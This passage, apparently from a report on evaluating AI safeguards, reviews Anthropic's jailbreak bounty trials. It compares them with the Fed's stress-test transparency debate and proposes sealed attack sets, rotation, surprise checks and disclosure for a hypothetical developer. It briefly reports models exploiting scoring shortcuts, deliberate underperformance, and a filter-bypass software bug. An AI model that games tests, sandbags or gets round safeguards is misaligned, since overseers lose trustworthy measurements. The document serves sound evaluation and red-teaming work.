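For the first trial in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the researchers invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 of them actively participated, trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimated that participants spent about 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

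Nobody got all ten answers, even when each answer needed only half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When the answers had to be about as detailed as an unprotected model's, the best result was six out of ten. One report that initially looked like a universal jailbreak relied on a software error that let users read up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. This error was a real flaw in the system, but not in the classifier that the trial was meant to test.

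The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. Anthropic built a newer version that raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In automated tests with jailbreaks held out from training, the model refused over 95% of attempts with the filters and 14% without them.

HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes how Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of its jailbreak defenses in February 2025. After roughly 3,700 hours of attempts, four participants had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total.

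The two results are compatible, so they don't show that the new attackers were better or that the first trial had missed something obvious. If attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours is exp(−4,720r). This falls to 5% when r is about one per 1,600 hours, so the first trial couldn't rule out a rate that high. At that rate, attackers would find about two in 3,700 hours on average. The trials also used different questions, and the prototype was stricter than later versions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of bringing in new people.

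Another bounty round had ended by May 22, 2025. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, participants from that round then moved to an invitation-only programme on Claude Opus 4, which also accepted new applicants. Returning attackers start with useful experience, but the system may have been patched against their earlier methods. Anthropic would learn more from these programmes if it reported the results of returning and new attackers separately.

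*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes a successor system whose output filter reads each answer together with the question that led to it. The earlier filter judged the answer without the question, a weakness that attackers had exploited. Participants testing the new system had to get eight answers with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's, and none got all eight in over 1,700 hours. By the same calculation, that result is compatible with one universal jailbreak per 570 hours or so, which makes it weaker evidence of robustness than the first trial's clean result, unless the later attackers were more skilled.

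### Whether to publish the test

Because sealed sets are secret, Larkfield can't check whether the attacks in them are fair, and mistakes may go unnoticed for years. American banks made a similar complaint about the Federal Reserve's stress tests.

Each year, the Fed uses its own models to project how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. Since 2020, the results have helped set how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) each bank must hold. The Fed published the recession scenario before each test, but only partly described its models. Banking groups sued for more openness in December 2024.

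In October 2025, the Fed proposed to publish the models in full, including their equations and coefficients, and to invite comments on them and on each year's scenario. Michelle Bowman, who leads the Fed's bank supervision, said the tests had suffered from limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and no meaningful way to appeal (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). In a memo supporting the change, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), Fed staff said they expected publication to increase confidence in the fairness of the tests, let academics and analysts suggest improvements, and help banks plan. But they accepted that banks might come to rely on the same models, and that the Fed might be slower to update its own while new risks built up.

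Michael Barr, a member of the Fed's board, voted against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would buy riskier assets wherever the published models underestimated the risk, and would tidy up their balance sheets before each test. He also expected banks to use their comments to object to whatever raised their requirements, while ignoring errors in their favour. Once the Fed had published a model, it couldn't take it back. In a speech the month before, Barr had compared publication to "handing out the questions to the test in advance", according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers.

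Barr calculated that three of the revised models would have made banks look about $115 billion better capitalised in the 2024 or 2025 test. Fed staff expected other changes to offset most of this. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the revised revenue model relied partly on the industry's own estimates.

In February 2026, the Fed kept existing capital buffers in place until 2027 so that it could first consider public feedback (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr objected that the requirements were now out of date, the kind of stagnation he had warned about (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, 2026). The Fed nevertheless approved the reforms by six votes to one on September 30 (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). Starting in 2028, it will also average each bank's results over two years. The Fed expects the reforms to halve the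 yearly swings in capital requirements without much effect on their overall level (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn).

It is too early to know whether banks will game the published models. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported that banks' total capital fell by the smallest amount since 2020 in the June 2026 test. But Barr had described the proposed scenario as mild by past standards, and banks had less to gain from preparing for the test because their buffers were frozen.

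Tern can write new attacks for each test and hand over the old ones afterwards, an option the Fed mostly lacks because it wants to use similar models each year. Tern can also publish its rules in advance, including the types of harm covered, the grading standard and how it draws lots. Larkfield would then know what the assistant has to withstand without knowing the attacks.

Larkfield should also be able to appeal after the measurement, because some sealed requests may be harmless. Barr's worry about one-sided comments applies here. If Larkfield challenges only the 24 successful attacks and has 6 of them thrown out, the rate drops from 12% to about 9% (18 of 194). But the grader may have missed some successes among the 176 attacks it marked as failures. Someone who doesn't know how the attacks were graded, or which were sealed, should therefore review a random sample of all 600.

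### Separate roles, new people and unannounced checks

Even with a sealed set, Tern's judgement affects the result, because Tern decides how hard to attack and how to describe what it finds. One remedy is to let Tern advise Larkfield on repairs and have another team judge them. If that team also works for Tern, it has no design of its own to defend, but it still has an interest in Larkfield's next contract. Using a separate organisation reduces the problem further, provided Tern doesn't choose it. The same organisation can supply the new attackers for the fourth stage, so Larkfield doesn't have to pay for two outside teams.

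Rotation brings in fresh ideas more gradually. Studies of financial auditors give no clear support for replacing a whole firm on a schedule, and a new red team would have to learn Larkfield's system. Tern could instead replace one of its four attackers every three months, which would leave three who know the system. The newcomer should spend the first week attacking without a briefing. If the newcomer quickly finds weaknesses that the others missed, the team has probably become too narrow.

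Colleagues who have never worked in Larkfield's offices can also review Tern's report. They should read the evidence and write down their own conclusions before they see Tern's, because otherwise they may only correct its wording. This review could reveal a conclusion that Tern had softened out of friendship, but not an attack that Tern never tried. Whether the reviewers are allowed to read the confidential evidence depends on Tern's contract.

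An unannounced check can catch a developer that behaves better when it expects to be checked. Charnock and colleagues list visits at the evaluator's discretion as one option for timing embedded assessments. Tern might arrive without warning to see whether the monitors are running and whether staff follow up on alerts. Larkfield would have to agree in advance to admit certain people at any time, because otherwise it could delay their entry and switch the monitors back on.

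Tern can run some surprise checks without a visit, by opening an ordinary customer account after the release and repeating a few attacks that the frozen version blocked. If they now work, Larkfield may have weakened a filter since the test, perhaps because users complained about refusals. Tern should repeat each attack several times on both versions, since some work only occasionally.

### Reports that state what the defender had seen

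If Larkfield can't afford a sealed set, it can at least tell readers that it didn't use one. Several proposals ask evaluators to describe the conditions of a test. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that even a technically rigorous evaluation can mislead if the report leaves out its context, including how independent the auditors were. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to give enough detail for readers to judge how far the results apply elsewhere.

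In its May 2026 guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI recommends that evaluators check for five problems: models that exploit shortcuts in the scoring, refusals that hide what a model can do, contamination, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. These checks can change a result substantially. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After METR excluded successes that came from exploiting shortcuts, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

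Contamination comes closest to the problem at Larkfield. OpenAI defines it as tasks, answers or close variants appearing in a model's training data, or the model being able to find them during the test. This definition would cover an assistant that Larkfield had trained on Tern's attacks. It wouldn't clearly cover a safeguards team that read the attacks and wrote a filter rule by hand, or that picked the best of 50 versions by their scores, since neither puts anything into training data. The guidance calls for details of the attackers' methods and budget, but not of what the safeguards team already knew about the attacks.

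Larkfield could fill that gap by adding a few sentences to its report, stating that its safeguards team saw 400 of the 600 attacks between March and May, received no results on the other 200, and froze the defence on June 1. It should also mention any changes since then and whether its logs had recorded earlier attacks by the same testers. Larkfield could disclose all of this without revealing any prompts. It could still lie, but a false statement about dates and logs is easier to disprove than a vague claim that the test was independent.

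### What the measures would cost

Published prices for this kind of work are scarce. The table gives an invented budget in which a skilled attacker costs $6,000 a week and can write ten good attacks in that time.

| Measure | Work | Cost | Delay to the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed set of 200 attacks | 20 person-weeks of writing | $120,000 | One week to run and grade |
| Separate team to judge and adapt | Four people for four weeks, including one week to learn the system | $96,000 | Four weeks |
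| Rotation of one attacker each quarter | Three weeks of learning for each newcomer | $72,000 a year | None |
| Review by colleagues who are not embedded | Two people for one week | $12,000 | One week |
| Unannounced checks each quarter | Two people for three days each time | About $29,000 a year | None |
| Statement of what the defender had seen | Two days of record-keeping | $2,400 | None |

The sealed set would cost less if Tern held back a third of the attacks it was going to write anyway. But Larkfield would then have fewer attacks to learn from during the joint work, so it would miss some repairs.

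For a large developer, the delay would probably matter more than the fees. The measures in the table would hold up a release by as much as six weeks if Larkfield did them one after another. It could save a week by having colleagues review the first results while the new attackers are still at work. Its engineers could also keep improving a separate copy of the assistant during the freeze. But if Larkfield then released that copy, the results would describe a version its customers never used.
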